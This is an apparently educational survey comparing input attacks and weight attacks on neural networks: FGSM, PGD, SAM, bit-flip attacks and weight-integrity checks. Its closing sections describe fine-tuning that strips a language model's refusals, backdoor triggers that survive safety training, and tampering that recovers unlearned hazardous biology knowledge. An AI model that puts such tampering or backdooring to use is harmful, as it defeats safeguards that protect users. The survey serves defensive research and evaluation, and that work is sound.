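To imitate a change Δ in the first-layer weights W, an attacker who can change only the image x needs an image perturbation d for which Wd = Δx, and sometimes none exists. Suppose a network has one pixel and two first-layer units, both with a weight of 1. Changing the pixel always moves both units by the same amount, while changing one weight moves only one of them. The same problem can arise in any first layer with more units than inputs.

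When a layer has fewer units than inputs, a solution d usually exists, but it may be plainly visible or take pixels outside their valid range. Changes to later layers can be even harder to imitate with an input change. For example, raising a last-layer bias by 100 can give a class a score that no image would produce in the original network.

Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, seek a correspondence that runs in both directions. They use the Jacobian, the table of rates at which the outputs change with each input and weight. Its singular values are the factors by which it stretches small changes in different directions. Their theorem says that input changes can match all weight changes of length up to γ if the inputs may move by up to

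γ × (largest singular value for the weights) / (smallest singular value for the inputs)

taking the worst case over the dataset. A corresponding formula covers the other direction. They conclude that stability in either space brings stability in the other.

The toy model has only one output, so it has one singular value for the weights, ‖x‖₂ = 2.236, and one for the inputs, ‖w‖₂ = 0.559. The first is 4 times the second, so matching a weight change of length 0.1 can take an input change of length 0.4, and a guarantee against input changes of up to 0.1 covers weight changes of only up to 0.025. In a deep network, the smallest singular value may be close to zero for some images, and the guarantee then covers almost no weight changes. The argument also relies on a linear approximation, which holds only for small changes. The theorem supports the idea that the two kinds of stability are related,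 but it doesn't show that a useful amount of one ensures a useful amount of the other.

It also lets the attacker choose a different weight change for each image, which a real attacker usually cannot do.

### The cost of sharing one change

In a small example, the image (1, 2) has the label +1 and the image (2, 1) has the label −1. The margin of an image is its score times its label, so it is positive when the classifier is right. The attacker may change each weight by 0.1.

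| Change to the weights | Effect on the margin of (1, 2) | Effect on the margin of (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (−0.1, −0.1) | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| (0.1, −0.1) | −0.1 | −0.1 |

With a separate weight change for each image, the attacker could lower each margin by 0.3. But the best change for one image is the worst for the other, and a single shared change can lower both margins by at most 0.1.

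Suppose the original weights are (−1, 1), which give both images a margin of 1. An image attack with ε = 0.1 lowers each margin by 0.2. An attacker can match this on one image by changing each weight by 0.067. Matching it on both images requires changing the weights by (0.2, −0.2), which is three times as large. This change has no effect on a third image, (1, 1), although an image attack could still move its score by 0.2. With only two weights to change, the attacker can generally match the effects on two images but not more.

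In general, by Evans and Tanner's theorem, one weight change can reproduce any set of separate effects if the layer's input vectors for the images are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. A layer with 784 inputs can have at most 784 linearly independent input vectors. With more images, an exact solution exists only if the desired effects happen to be compatible, and otherwise the formula gives the closest approximation. Even when an exact solution exists, the weight change may be very large if similar images need different effects.

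FGSM and PGD avoid this cost, but the Bit-Flip Attack has to pay it.

### An attack on both at once

Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, extended PGD to change the image and the weights together. Each step has three parts:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for every pixel and every weight.
2. Move each pixel by 0.01 and each weight by 0.0005 in the direction that raises the loss.
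3. Clip the pixels to within ε_x of their original values and the weights to within ε_w of theirs.

The attack ran for 100 steps against networks that classify MNIST digits. Each network had four fully connected layers, with 128, 64, 32 and 10 units, and no biases. Over those steps, a pixel could cross its whole range, while a weight could move by at most 0.05.

Tsai and colleagues measured each network's accuracy over a range of values for ε_x and ε_w and summarised it as an area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is higher if accuracy falls more slowly as the limits increase.

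Protection against one kind of change hardly helped against the other. A network trained on PGD images (ε_x = 0.09) was less accurate under weight changes than an ordinarily trained one. A network trained to tolerate weight changes did only slightly better than the ordinary one on altered images, even though its training loss also included a small penalty for sensitivity to inputs. The best network was trained on PGD images with a penalty for sensitivity to weight changes, and its AUC was about 24% higher than with PGD training alone. It also beat a network trained with penalties for both kinds of sensitivity but without PGD images, so the penalties do not seem to fully replace training on actual attacks.

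These were small networks with an easy task, and the comparison was not perfectly controlled. Tsai and colleagues trained the ordinary network with one set of optimiser settings and followed a different procedure for PGD training. Such differences can matter, since Hector and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate greatly changed how many bit flips a similar digit classifier withstood. Tsai and colleagues also do not specify whether the attacker computes new weights for each image or has to use the same ones for the whole test set. If each image or small batch got its own weights, the attack would be stronger than any attack possible on a shared model.

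### What the bound measures

The penalties come from a bound on how much the joint attack can raise one class's score relative to another's. The bound is derived by repeating the linear calculation layer by layer.

An input change of ε_x alters each first-layer sum by at most ε_x times the L1 norm of that unit's weights. Let R₁ be the largest such norm in the first layer, and let R₂ and R₃ be the same for the next two layers. A ReLU never increases the difference between two values, so the change grows by a factor of at most R₂ in the second layer and R₃ in the third. Let D be the L1 norm of the difference between the two classes' weights in the last layer. With the weights unchanged, the input attack can shift the relative score by at most ε_x R₁R₂R₃D.

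If the attacker also changes the weights, each of these norms can grow. A unit with d inputs has d weights, and raising the size of each by ε_w adds dε_w to their L1 norm. The first part of the bound is therefore

τ = ε_x (R₁ + d₁ε_w)(R₂ + d₂ε_w)(R₃ + d₃ε_w)(D + 2d₄ε_w)

where d₁ to d₄ are the numbers of inputs to the four layers. The second part covers the direct effect of changing the weights:

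ζ = ε_w (DR₃R₂‖x‖₁ + DR₃‖h₁‖₁ + D‖h₂‖₁ + 2‖h₃‖₁)

Here h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the outputs of the first three layers when the attacker changes their weights, within the allowed limits, to make these outputs as large as possible. Each term starts with an error of ε_w times the L1 norm of a layer's input, which the later layers then magnify. The starting error has the same form as the effect of a weight attack on a linear score, ε‖x‖₁.

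A hypothetical example shows how strongly the two changes can interact. Let R₁, R₂ and R₃ be 3, D be 2 and ε_x be 0.1. Without weight changes, τ is 0.1 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 5.4. Let the layers have 784, 128, 64 and 32 inputs, as in a network of the size that Tsai and colleagues used. Allowing each weight to change by up to 0.01 then raises τ to 0.1 × 10.84 × 4.28 × 3.64 × 2.64, or about 44.6. Most of the increase comes from the first layer, where each unit has 784 weights.

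The bound assumes that errors add up in the worst possible way in every layer. In practice many would cancel, so the bound greatly overstates what an attacker could achieve. The bound can still be useful in training, because reducing τ and ζ tends to keep the weights and the values between layers small. Tsai and colleagues add α times the largest τ and β times the largest ζ to the ordinary loss, where α and β set the strength of each penalty.

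In a companion paper, *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021), the same researchers explain why they penalise a bound instead of training directly against weight attacks. In ordinary adversarial training, the attacker changes the image and the trainer changes the weights. If the attacker changes the weights too, both adjust the same numbers, the attacker to raise the loss and the trainer to lower it. A simple way around this is to treat the attacker's change as temporary.

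### Attacking the weights to improve a network

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020, perturbs the weights to increase the loss at every training step, then undoes the perturbation. It is meant to improve accuracy on new, unaltered data. Some researchers believe that networks generalise better at a flat minimum, where the loss stays low when the weights change slightly. Researchers still dispute how reliable this connection is.

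*SAM-on-the-Curve* (2026) gives the usual formula for the attack:

change to the weights = ρ × g / ‖g‖₂

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and ρ is the maximum L2 norm of the weight change. The derivation is the same as for FGSM, but with weights in place of inputs and the L2 norm in place of the max norm.

In the toy model, g is (−0.5, −1). With ρ at 0.1, the attack moves the weights from (0.5, −0.25) to about (0.455, −0.339). The gradient at this new point is (−0.556, −1.111), about 11% larger than before. SAM then goes back to the original weights and takes its training step with the new gradient. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights become (0.556, −0.139), whereas ordinary training would have given (0.55, −0.15). In a deep network, the new gradient can also point in a different direction, which steers training away from places where the loss rises steeply.

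The extra gradient roughly doubles the computation needed for training. SAM avoids a larger increase by computing one weight change for a whole batch of examples, which makes the attack weaker. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Dynamic Reweighting*, point out that separate weight changes for each example always raise the average loss at least as much as a shared one. Separate changes for a batch of 32 would take 64 forward and 64 backward passes, compared with two of each for SAM. Their compromise still uses one shared change but emphasizes examples whose gradients change quickly when computing it. It took 18% more computation than SAM on average and gave consistently better results on language tasks.

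Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which Wu and colleagues also introduced in 2020, combines this idea with adversarial training. It finds adversarial images, changes the weights to raise the loss on those images further, then uses the gradient at the changed weights to update the original ones. AWP uses the weight attack only as a training step to improve robustness to altered images. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) instead treats tolerance of large weight changes as a goal in itself.

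### From weights to images

In *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) tested whether SAM alone makes a network more robust to altered images. The table shows some of their CIFAR-100 results for a variant of ResNet-18. Adam and SGD are standard training algorithms. Robust accuracy is the accuracy under AutoAttack, with perturbations limited to an L2 norm of at most 32/255.

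| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 76.0% | 3.4% |
| SGD | 76.5% | 11.4% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.5 | 77.8% | 30.1% |
| Adversarial training, L2 norm up to 16/255 | 74.3% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial training, L2 norm up to 128/255 | 64.2% | 57.5% |
| Adversarial training, max norm up to 8/255 | 58.3% | 52.4% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise the rise in robust accuracy from 3.4% with Adam to 25.4% with SAM. SGD already reaches 11.4%. Compared with SGD, SAM a little more than doubles robust accuracy and also raises clean accuracy.

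The attack in this test is also very weak. Its L2 limit is about 0.125, while the usual limit of 8/255 on each of a CIFAR image's 3,072 values allows an L2 norm of up to about 1.74, roughly fourteen times as large. The robust accuracies in the table are therefore not comparable with those for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at a max norm of 8/255, where a network trained only with SAM would probably do very badly.

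Zhang and colleagues' results weaken their case for SAM as a lightweight substitute for adversarial training when accuracy matters most. In their table, adversarial training with a small limit of 16/255 more than doubles SAM's robust accuracy, and it loses only 2.2 points of clean accuracy compared with SGD, or 4.4 compared with SAM at ρ = 0.4. SAM remains attractive to someone who can't accept any loss of clean accuracy or who wants to avoid the extra computation of running PGD during training.

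The gain from SAM also varies between networks. On CIFAR-10, SAM with ρ = 0.1 raised robust accuracy from 31.7% to 43.6% for the same ResNet, but only from 39.6% to 42.0% for a wider one. On Tiny-ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 2.5% to 10.4% at best, compared with 32.8% for adversarial training.

AWP gave slightly better robust accuracy than either method alone. Adding weight perturbation to adversarial training on CIFAR-10 raised robust accuracy from 79.5% to 80.1% in one version and from 84.8% to 86.3% in another. Clean accuracy fell by 2.5 points in the first version and rose by 0.5 in the second.

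### Why SAM helps only a little

Zhang and colleagues explain the partial protection using a single layer. Changing its input gives W(x + δ) = Wx + Wδ, and changing its weights gives (W + Δ)x = Wx + Δx. In both cases the later layers receive a disturbed version of Wx, so learning to tolerate one disturbance may help with the other. But the two disturbances can differ, because Wδ depends on the layer's weights and Δx depends on the image.

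They also analyse a linear classifier with two kinds of feature. The first is a single feature that is always +1 or −1 and usually matches the label, and a small change cannot reverse its sign. The other n features are noisy, with mean ηy, where y is the label and η is small. Together these features help predict the label, but an attacker can easily shift them toward the opposite label. A more robust classifier gives relatively more weight to the first feature.

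Adversarial training with a limit of ε multiplies this relative weight by η / (η − ε), while SAM multiplies it by about 1 + ⅔ε². Both methods increase it, but SAM does so far less for the same numerical limit. If η is 0.1 and ε is 0.05, adversarial training doubles the relative weight and SAM raises it by about 0.17%. SAM would need an ε of about 1.2 to double it, well outside the range in which the approximation holds. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation does not apply directly to networks with many layers.

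Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, give a different reason for the limited benefit. They apply the same equivalence between input and weight changes to the last layer of weights, which turns a network's internal features φ into class scores. They show that if the loss is flat with respect to these weights, it can rise only slowly as the image changes, but this holds only in a small region around the image where they measured flatness.

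Their measure of sharpness for one image is

κ = ‖w‖² × (sum of p(1 − p) over the classes) × ‖φ‖²

where w holds the last-layer weights and p is the probability of each class. The middle factor depends only on confidence. With two classes it is 0.5 when the network is undecided and about 0.02 when it gives one class a probability of 99%. High confidence therefore makes the loss look flat, whether or not the answer is right.

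Walter and colleagues multiplied the last-layer weights of trained networks by factors from 0.25 to 50. Larger factors made the networks more confident and the loss flatter. With a factor of 50, the loss stayed almost constant at first as an attack moved an image away from the original, then rose sharply. If the last layer has no biases, scaling its weights multiplies every class score by the same factor, which doesn't change which class has the highest score. The rescaled network gives every image, including adversarial ones, the same label as before, so its loss can be much flatter without the network being any harder to fool.

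They also tracked sharpness during a PGD attack on ResNet-18 at ε = 8/255. It peaked at the boundary between two classes, where the network was least certain, then fell to nearly zero as the image moved into a region where the network was confidently wrong. Adversarial images thus often lie in flat regions too. This helps explain why SAM does better against tiny changes than its performance against larger ones would suggest, since it can widen the flat region around an image without removing the wrong answers beyond it.

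Earlier evidence on flatness was mixed. *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) compared two ResNets with similar clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but robust accuracies of 0.0% and 44.71%. Plotted against weight changes, the loss looked about equally flat for both networks, but plots against image changes differed clearly. Each plot shows only two directions, however, and could easily miss the few in which a weight change does serious damage. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) measured both average and worst-case flatness and found that the more robust of the adversarially trained networks tended to lie in flatter minima. It measured the loss on adversarial images and compared adversarially trained networks with one another, so it does not show that they tolerate weight changes better than ordinary networks do.

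### From images to weights

Both Tsai and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues found that training against weight changes helps against altered images, slightly in one case and more clearly in the other. The strength of the attacks probably explains some of the difference. Tsai and colleagues trained their robust network for pixel changes of 0.09, which on a 784-pixel digit can have an L2 norm of about 2.5, or 20 times the limit that Zhang and colleagues used. This comparison is rough because the datasets and training methods also differ.

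The more worrying finding was that adversarial training made a network less robust to weight changes. This concerns the opposite direction, which Zhang and colleagues did not test.

The scale of the weights may be part of the reason. Adversarial training penalises large weights, as the formula for logistic regression shows. The classifier with weights (−1, 1) gives the image (1, 2) a score of 1. With ε at 0.1, an image attack lowers the score by 0.2 and a weight attack lowers it by 0.3. If training halves the weights, the score falls to 0.5 and the image attack lowers it by 0.1, which is still a fifth of the score. But the weight attack still lowers it by 0.3, which is now 60% of the score instead of 30%. A network with smaller weights can therefore look more fragile under a fixed ε_w even if its answers are the same. Limiting each weight change to a percentage of the weight would avoid this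 problem.

Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, ran a test in which the scale of the weights matters less. They set randomly chosen weights to zero, as a defective memory cell might, in a digit classifier with three convolutional layers. Multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same number would not change which weights become zero or what share of the layer's strength is lost. Adversarial training still made the network more sensitive to these faults. Its accuracy on clean images began to fall at a lower fault rate than the ordinary network's, and the gap widened noticeably once more than 20% of the weights were zero.

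Without faults, the adversarially trained network correctly classified 98.4% of clean images and 91.2% of images under PGD with ε at 0.3. With 40% of its weights set to zero, these figures fell to 70.4% and 60.5%. The result depended heavily on which weights failed, and the standard deviation of clean accuracy at that fault rate was 31 percentage points over five runs. The adversarially trained network also received five extra epochs of training after the ten ordinary ones, so the two networks differed in training length as well as training data.

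Dangarikar and Merkel suggest that adversarial training pushes the boundaries between classes away from the training images, and that faults push them back. They say their results are consistent with this explanation but do not confirm it. Their experiment supports Tsai and colleagues' finding with a different architecture and a different kind of weight change. However, both studies used small networks and handwritten digits, so they do not show whether adversarial training has the same drawback in large networks.

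These training methods prepare a network for different changes from those a bit-flip attack makes. SAM spreads a small change over all the weights, while a bit flip makes a large change to one. In the earlier example of an 8-bit layer with a step size of 0.01, flipping the top bit of a weight changes it by 1.28. That is more than two and a half times the largest ρ in the CIFAR-100 results above, where ρ limits the L2 norm of the change to the whole network. The attacker also searches for bits that do unusual damage, whereas SAM takes one gradient step. A network could therefore become flatter in SAM's sense and still be easy to break with a few well-chosen flips.

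## How the two threat models compare

An attacker can often cause the same wrong answer by changing an image or by changing a weight, but the two attacks require different access and allow different defences. The table compares the main cases. All the bit flips in it are memory faults.

| | FGSM and PGD on images | One flip in a floating-point weight | Bit-Flip Attack on 8-bit weights | Flips for chosen images | Flips in language models |
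|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can attempt it | anyone who can submit an image | anyone who can cause a fault in the model's memory | someone who can cause faults at chosen bits | someone who can cause faults at chosen bits | someone who can cause faults at chosen bits |
| What they must know | the weights, a substitute model, or answers to queries | nothing, if a lucky hit is enough | the weights, where they are in memory, a few images | the same, plus the chosen images | the weights or a related public model, and where the weights are in memory |
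| What limits the change | ε for each pixel | which bits the hardware can flip | number of flips, and which bits can flip | the same, plus harm to other images | number of flips, and which bits can flip |
| Inputs affected | the altered image | all | all | chosen images, one class, or images with a trigger | all, or chosen questions |
| How long it lasts | one answer | until a reload | until a reload | until a reload | until a reload |
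| Evidence | the image, if the owner keeps it | a changed weight, often extreme outputs | changed weights, accuracy near chance | changed weights, often near-normal accuracy | changed weights, often nonsense or repeated answers |
| Defences | adversarial training, smoothing, verification | activation limits, quantisation, integrity checks | binary or clustered weights, integrity checks | clustered weights, integrity checks | integrity checks |

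An attack on inputs and weights together, like the one that Tsai and colleagues simulated, would require both kinds of access.

### Access and knowledge

Almost anyone can attempt an input attack, because a classifier's ordinary users already submit images to it. NIST's current taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes some real cases. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. Such attackers may not use gradients. Researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, all made with simple techniques such as cropping and blurring. FGSM and PGD are more useful for estimating what a capable attacker could do than for describing typical attacks.

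Few users can cause a memory fault, because the attacker has to run a program on the same machine or get physical access to the chip. Rakin and colleagues were particularly concerned about phones and other small devices, which usually lack the data checks found in large computers.

An attacker who cannot see a classifier's weights can still attack it by querying it, even if it returns only labels. Vassilev and colleagues note that recent methods usually need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker who wants to make a precise bit flip must know where the weight is in memory but, as Almalky and colleagues point out, does not need to know its exact value.

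### Reach, duration and evidence

An FGSM image affects only the model's answer for that image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a classifier when added to most images, but the attacker still has to add it to each one. A changed weight affects every user's images until someone restores it. The laser faults described earlier are an exception, because they changed a value only as the chip read it.

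An altered image looks ordinary and leaves no other trace. A lasting bit flip makes the weights in memory differ from a clean copy, and it may also cause visible errors. Guo and colleagues note that random flips in floating-point weights often produce extreme or invalid numbers that stop the program with an error. This is one reason they look for flips that keep a weight within its normal range.

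### NIST's classification

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks partly by when they happen and what the attacker controls. FGSM and PGD are evasion attacks, which happen after training and require control of the test data. Changing a model's parameters is model poisoning, which belongs to the training stage and requires control of the model. A bit flip in a running classifier fits neither class, since the attacker changes parameters after training. Their description of model poisoning as directly modifying a trained model comes closest, but their examples are malicious updates to a model that many devices train together and tampered models from suppliers.

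Rowhammer appears in the taxonomy only as a way to extract information about a model, and the glossary defines it similarly. A company using the taxonomy as a checklist would therefore find advice about altered images and untrustworthy suppliers, but none about faults that damage a model. However, Vassilev and colleagues advise combining ordinary cybersecurity practices with defences specific to machine learning.

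### Why the budgets cannot be compared

There is no good way to compare the size of an ε of 8/255 with that of a 13-bit-flip budget. Researchers usually choose ε to keep the change to an image hard to see, but an attacker can submit a more heavily altered image with no more effort. A limit on flips represents effort, because each flip takes time and requires a susceptible memory cell, but it does not directly limit how far a weight moves.

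The kind of gradient that helps an attacker most also differs between the two budgets. Suppose two models each have 1,000 values that an attacker could change, and the L1 norm of the gradient is 10 in both. The gradient is 0.01 for every value in one model, while in the other it is 10 for a single value and zero for the rest.

| Change | Predicted rise in loss, even gradient | Predicted rise in loss, concentrated gradient |
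|---|---|---|
| Every value by 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| The best single value by 1.28 | 0.0128 | 12.8 |

Many small changes are equally effective against both models. One large change badly damages the model with the concentrated gradient but barely affects the one with the even gradient. Any conversion between ε and the number of flips would therefore depend on the model.

An attack that flips bits in the stored weights also depends on the machine. An input attacker can change any pixel by up to ε in either direction, as long as the value stays within the valid range, but an attacker limited to 13 bit flips can use only susceptible memory cells, some of which flip in only one direction. Two computers running the same model may therefore allow very different attacks with the same number of flips. Tsai and colleagues made small changes to every weight instead, but they still set separate limits for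 pixels and weights and measured accuracy for many combinations of the two.

### One classifier and three attackers

A more useful comparison starts from the attacker's position. Suppose an online marketplace uses an image classifier to reject photographs of banned goods. The classifier is an adversarially trained ResNet with 8-bit weights, and it runs on a rented server that loads the weights from a file.

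A seller who can only submit images may try to get a photograph of a knife accepted. The seller can estimate the gradient from the marketplace's answers or prepare the image on a substitute model. If the attack works, the classifier accepts that photograph but treats everyone else's as before. Adversarial training makes success less likely but does not rule it out. Limiting queries makes estimating the gradient harder but does not hinder an attack prepared on a substitute model. A human reviewer would probably catch the photograph, because a change too small to notice leaves the knife recognisable.

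A tenant who rents another part of the same server may be able to flip bits in the classifier's weights. Random flips would do little harm if the weights are 8-bit. If the tenant knows the weights and their location, a dozen or so flips could reduce the classifier's accuracy to chance for everyone. A handful of different flips might instead make it accept one chosen photograph. The tenant cannot set weights to arbitrary values, some memory cells will not flip, and the damage disappears when the server reloads the weights from file.

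Adversarial training does not defend against the tenant. The marketplace could keep the tenant out by using a server it shares with nobody. Error-correcting memory would repair most isolated bit flips, and checks on the weights could detect others. But if the faults give the tenant control of the whole machine, as in the recent attacks on graphics cards, these limits no longer apply.

An attacker who can edit the weight file, such as an employee, an intruder or the company that supplied the model, does not need to induce faults. They can change every weight by any amount, which allows attacks that would be infeasible with bit flips, such as removing the effect of adversarial training while keeping ordinary accuracy high. Restarting the server only reloads the altered file. Access controls can keep outsiders away from the file, and comparing it with a trusted earlier copy would reveal any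 edit. But if the supplier altered the model before delivery, the marketplace has no clean copy for comparison and would have to find the problem by testing the model.

### Checking the weights

Weights are easier to protect than images because, as Hong and colleagues note, they normally stay constant while a model runs. The owner can compute a short summary of the clean weights, store it safely, and periodically recompute it from the weights in memory. If the two summaries differ, either the weights or the stored summary has changed.

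The simplest summary is a checksum, which adds up a group of weights. Suppose a group contains the integers 16, −112, 5 and 40, with a sum of −51. Flipping the top bit of the first weight turns it from 16 into −112, so the sum becomes −179 and the check detects the fault. But if the attacker also flips the top bit of the second weight, that weight changes from −112 to 16 and the sum returns to −51.

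*RADAR* (2021) uses a secret key to reverse the signs of some weights before adding them. If the key reverses only the first weight in the example, the sum is −83 before the two flips and 173 afterwards, so the check detects them. Other pairs of flips can still cancel, but an attacker without the key cannot tell which. *RADAR* also forms groups from weights that are far apart. With 128 weights in eight groups, one group contains weights 0, 8, 16, ..., 120. Flips in neighbouring weights cannot cancel because those weights are in different groups.

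Larger groups require less storage but give flips more chances to cancel. *HASHTAG* (2021) instead uses hashes, short signatures computed so that a change in the data almost always changes the signature. It reports detecting 100% of bit flips in its tests with no loss of accuracy. This cannot be guaranteed for every possible change, because there are far more possible sets of weights than signatures. *HASHTAG* also discusses a defence that trains a smaller network to check the main network's answers. This takes more computation and storage, and an attacker could flip bits in the checking network too.

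*SANAI* (2026) compares two ways of hiding check data inside the weights. One uses an error-detecting code that catches any single flip in a block of weights. The other reduces each block to one number and records whether that number falls on an odd or even step of a scale. Flipping a weight's second-highest bit moves the number by one step, so the check always catches it. Flipping the top bit moves the number by two steps, which doesn't change whether the step is odd or even, so the check misses the flip.

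The step method mainly misses flips in low bits, which do little harm, and flips in the top bit, which do the most. Missing top-bit flips is a serious gap because attackers prefer that bit. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which covers models that control robots, 96 of the 100 flips chosen for one attack were in top bits. Doubling the step size closes the gap, but detection of flips in the second-highest bit then falls from 100% to 52%, and in the next bit from 50% to 24%. The error-detecting code is the better choice against an attacker.

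Storing check data separately takes memory. For a model with seven billion 8-bit weights, one check byte for every eight bytes of weights adds about 0.9 GB, and the checks also take time. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* proposes protecting only the 3.1% to 5.3% of weights that its attacks found most useful. This takes much less memory and time, but an attacker who knows which weights are protected may succeed by searching among the others, as Guo and colleagues did with a language model. Shuffling the weights in memory can't replace the checks, because an attacker may be able to work out a fixed arrangement, and repeatedly moving gigabytes of weights takes a lot of memory bandwidth.

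If the owner checks the weights every ten minutes, a fault that occurs at a random moment affects the answers for five minutes on average before the next check. Checking stored weights also misses faults that change a value only as the chip reads it. A check covers only the numbers the owner includes, so it should include biases and step sizes as well as weights.

After a failed check, the owner can reload clean weights from a copy that the attacker cannot reach. *SANAI* reports that its error-detecting design, which leaves this recovery to software, is 40% smaller and 2.6 times faster than a version that also corrects errors. *LM-Fix* (2025) combines detection and rapid recovery for language models. Reloading restores the weights but does not fix the weakness in the memory, so the attacker may be able to flip the same bits again. Even if the checks catch every attempt, repeated reloads could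 interrupt the service.

### Why images have no equivalent check

A model's owner can compute the hash of a user's photograph but has no clean version to compare it with. Even proof that nobody had edited the file would not rule out an attack, because an attacker can alter the object being photographed. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed spectacle frames that fool face recognition and stickers that make a classifier misread road signs. A camera could attach a valid digital signature to its picture of the altered sign, and the classifier would still misread it.

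A detector would therefore have to judge the image's content. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten proposed detectors, and Tramèr later showed that detecting adversarial examples is essentially as hard as classifying them correctly. The defences that have held up best work on the classifier instead:

- Adversarial training has the costs described earlier, in computation and usually in accuracy on clean images.
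- Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. It can prove that no change below a certain L2 norm would alter the answer, but only for some images, and it lowers accuracy.
- Formal verification proves similar limits mathematically, but it is expensive and difficult to apply to large networks.

Adversarial training protects a model by changing its weights, so an attacker who can edit the weights can remove that protection. Integrity checks on the weights therefore help preserve a defence against altered images, even though they cannot detect such images.

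### Changing weights without a fault

Vassilev and colleagues also count publicly available weights and fine-tuning services as ways to control a model. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples, and an attacker can use it to make a language model answer requests it would normally refuse. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, cite an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on ten examples was enough to do this. *TamperBench* (2026) tests 21 language models with public weights against nine tampering attacks. According to the paper, such attacks are becoming easier with methods that need little computation, such as LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

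An attacker can also publish an altered model for others to download. Vassilev and colleagues cite evidence that hidden triggers can survive later fine-tuning and safety training. A published hash lets users confirm that they received the file the publisher intended, but it does not show that the publisher was honest. Testing the downloaded model may not be enough, because researchers have made models that behave normally at full precision and become harmful when the user quantises their weights.

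Changes to a model's weights can have physical effects. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, a collaborator patched a robot's model with changes equivalent to 100 chosen bit flips. The robot had put a block in a bowl in 14 of 20 attempts before the patch, and it succeeded in none of 20 afterward. With 100 random flips instead, it succeeded in 16 of 20.

### Using weight changes to predict input attacks

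Che and colleagues tested whether tampering with a model can reveal how vulnerable it is to prompts. Evaluators cannot try every prompt, so the worst behaviour they find is a lower bound on the worst the model might do. If tampering nearly always draws out behaviour at least as bad as the most effective prompt does, it could give a more cautious estimate.

"Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities" used eight methods to make the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget biology knowledge that could be misused. The study took eight versions from each method, added one public model for a total of 65, and tried to recover the knowledge with five input attacks and six tampering attacks. The input attacks searched for text that would work with any question. Two of the tampering attacks changed values inside the model as it ran, and the other four changed its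 weights, either by pruning or by fine-tuning on harmless text or biology papers.

The table shows accuracy on a multiple-choice biology test, where guessing gives about 25%. It uses the version of each forgetting method that best combined forgetting with general ability.

| Model | Before attack | After best input attack | After best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
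| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Fine-tuning shows that representation rerouting left most of the knowledge in the model, although input attacks alone suggest that it removed almost all of it. Each fine-tuning attack used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, and a single step raised accuracy by over 25 points for six of the eight methods. Only tamper attack resistance withstood fine-tuning well, but that model often had difficulty writing fluently.

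The better of the two attacks that fine-tuned models on biology papers matched or beat the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute supplied another input attack that most of the team could not see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. Fine-tuning therefore usually gives a cautious estimate of how well input attacks can do, but not a guaranteed upper limit.

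Tampering results also improved predictions of the best input attack's success. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation was 0.77 using input attacks alone and 0.83 when tampering attacks were included, raising the variation explained from about 59% to 69%. Pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text were among the attacks whose success correlated with that of input attacks. Their success also correlated, though less strongly, with that of the institute's attack.

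All 65 models came from the same original, and many were successive versions from one training run, so they are far from 65 independent tests. Che and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on nine models, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with them. Fine-tuning again tended to beat input attacks, but the success of tampering attacks had no clear correlation with the success of input attacks. It did correlate well with the success of a separate attack that used several rounds of conversation.

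The attacks in these experiments were designed to recover an ability that training had suppressed, whereas FGSM and the Bit-Flip Attack are designed to make a working model fail. None of the tampering attacks flipped bits. The results therefore do not show that a classifier easily damaged by bit flips is also easily fooled by altered images. The image experiments described earlier found only limited transfer of robustness between inputs and weights.
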